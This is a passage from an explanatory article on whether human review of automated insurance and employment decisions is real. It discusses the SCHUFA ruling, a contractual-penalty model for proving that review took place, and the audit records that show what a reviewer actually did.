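There are three exceptions: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, and when the person has explicitly consented. An insurer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the claimant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

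The word "solely" seems to let the insurer avoid these rules by having an employee click approve on each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed a similar loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score, and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the bank would have made the decision without knowing how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed her no explanation under these rules.

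Suppose an outside company gives each insurance claim a fraud score, and the insurer's handlers refuse nearly every claim that scores above 80. The scoring company may be making automated decisions, even though a handler signs every letter. The court didn't set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong. Its judgment dealt with a score that one company passes to another, so it doesn't directly settle how much an insurer's own reviewer must do.

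California's September 2026 law on dismissals decided by AI alone raises the same question for employers about how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone. Htin also cites a California proposal that would require real-time monitoring, and human approval before an AI system acts on critical infrastructure. Prior approval is easier to verify than a real contribution to the decision, but a person can also approve an action without really considering it.

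### A promise to pay if review fails

A client can't tell from a finished piece of work whether a capable person checked it. Bauer asks whether a contract could reveal this. A firm could promise to pay several times the client's loss if an error gets through, a promise that would be too expensive for a firm that only pretends to review. The "penalties" in Bauer's model are these payments agreed between companies, not fines from a regulator.

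The firm must promise to pay more than the loss because a client can't prove every error. Suppose a client can prove at most 85 percent of errors, and that this share falls by 40 percent, to 51 percent, because the firm and its checkers use the same underlying AI model and miss the same mistakes. To cover a 5,000-euro loss on average, the firm must then promise about 9,800 euros, or 1.96 times the loss.

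A court may refuse to enforce such a promise. Under English law since 2015, an agreed payment fails if it is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest. Bauer makes three main assumptions about what courts do:

- If a court accepts that keeping capable reviewers is a legitimate interest, it enforces the promise up to a fixed maximum. Otherwise it awards only the loss.
- A court accepts that interest only if the payment people currently expect would be large enough, in a case of that type, to distinguish real review from a pretence.
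- Cases differ in how large the payment must be.

What people expect courts to enforce therefore affects what courts do enforce. Let *m* be the expected payment as a multiple of the loss, *F(m)* the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough, and *λ* the most a court will add to the loss. The next expected multiple is

*D(m) = 1 + λF(m)*

For England, Bauer sets *λ* at 3, so the maximum is four times the loss. If people start out expecting a multiple above about 1.77, the expectation rises towards 4; below that, it falls to 1. An expected multiple of 2, for example, is enough in about 46 percent of cases, and the expectation rises to 2.38. A multiple of 1.6 is enough in only about 8 percent of cases, and the expectation falls to 1.23, then to 1. At a multiple of 1, no promise can show that a firm's review is real.

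Bauer stresses the result about insurance. If insurers withdraw cover, firms may be unable to pay more than 1.5 times the loss. Courts then see no promises that work, and expectations fall. In the model, a withdrawal that lasts three periods pushes expectations below the dividing line, and they don't recover when cover returns unless an outside shock lifts them.

Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the interest on which the argument depends, and says a single ruling against it in any country would defeat the argument there. The numbers come from a few legal sources and assumed ranges. A computer check supports the logic of part of the proof, but not its assumptions. Firms could also word their contracts to avoid the penalty rule. Bauer discloses running a compliance firm, which may benefit from attention to the subject.

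The model also doesn't measure whether reviewers catch errors. A firm with an unusually accurate system might be able to make the same promise without any reviewers, so a client who wants to know whether anyone checked the work needs other evidence.

### Records of a real review

A court or auditor needs to know what the reviewer saw, what she did and whether she could have changed the result. IAPP notes that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. The chart shows who has the job, but not how she does it.

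| What the auditor wants to know | Useful record | Weak substitute |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewer know? | A copy of her screen at the time, and a list of the documents she opened | Her name and the time of approval |
| What did she add? | Notes of the call to the plumber, or her own decision from before she saw the system's | A ticked box marked "reviewed" |
| Could she refuse? | Earlier refusals, and whether the payments really stopped | A job description that gives her the power |
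| Did she have the time and skill? | Her caseload that day, her training and her results on planted errors | An organisational chart |
| Who accepted the system's weaknesses? | A director's signed approval of the thresholds, with the known error rates | The vendor's sales material |

These records have to be linked. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data to the recommendation, the decision, the action and its effect. For the burst pipe, an auditor could follow the claim from the missing date to the phone call, the approval and the bank transfer. If the reviewer approved the payment before she made the call, the call played no part in her decision.

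A low rate of refusals doesn't prove that review is a formality. Green reports that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the system too often, but a good reviewer will also agree with a good system nearly every time. A quota of refusals would push reviewers to reject sound decisions. An auditor learns more from the cases where the reviewer disagreed with the system, by checking later evidence to see whether the reviewer was right.

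According to Bauer, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and requires both provider and deployer to keep the logs for at least six months. Those logs may include the system's recommendation but not which documents the reviewer opened or whom she called. Six months may also be too short, because a claimant whose roof keeps leaking might not sue until a year after the insurer refuses her claim. The insurer should keep the full record for as long as the claimant can still sue.
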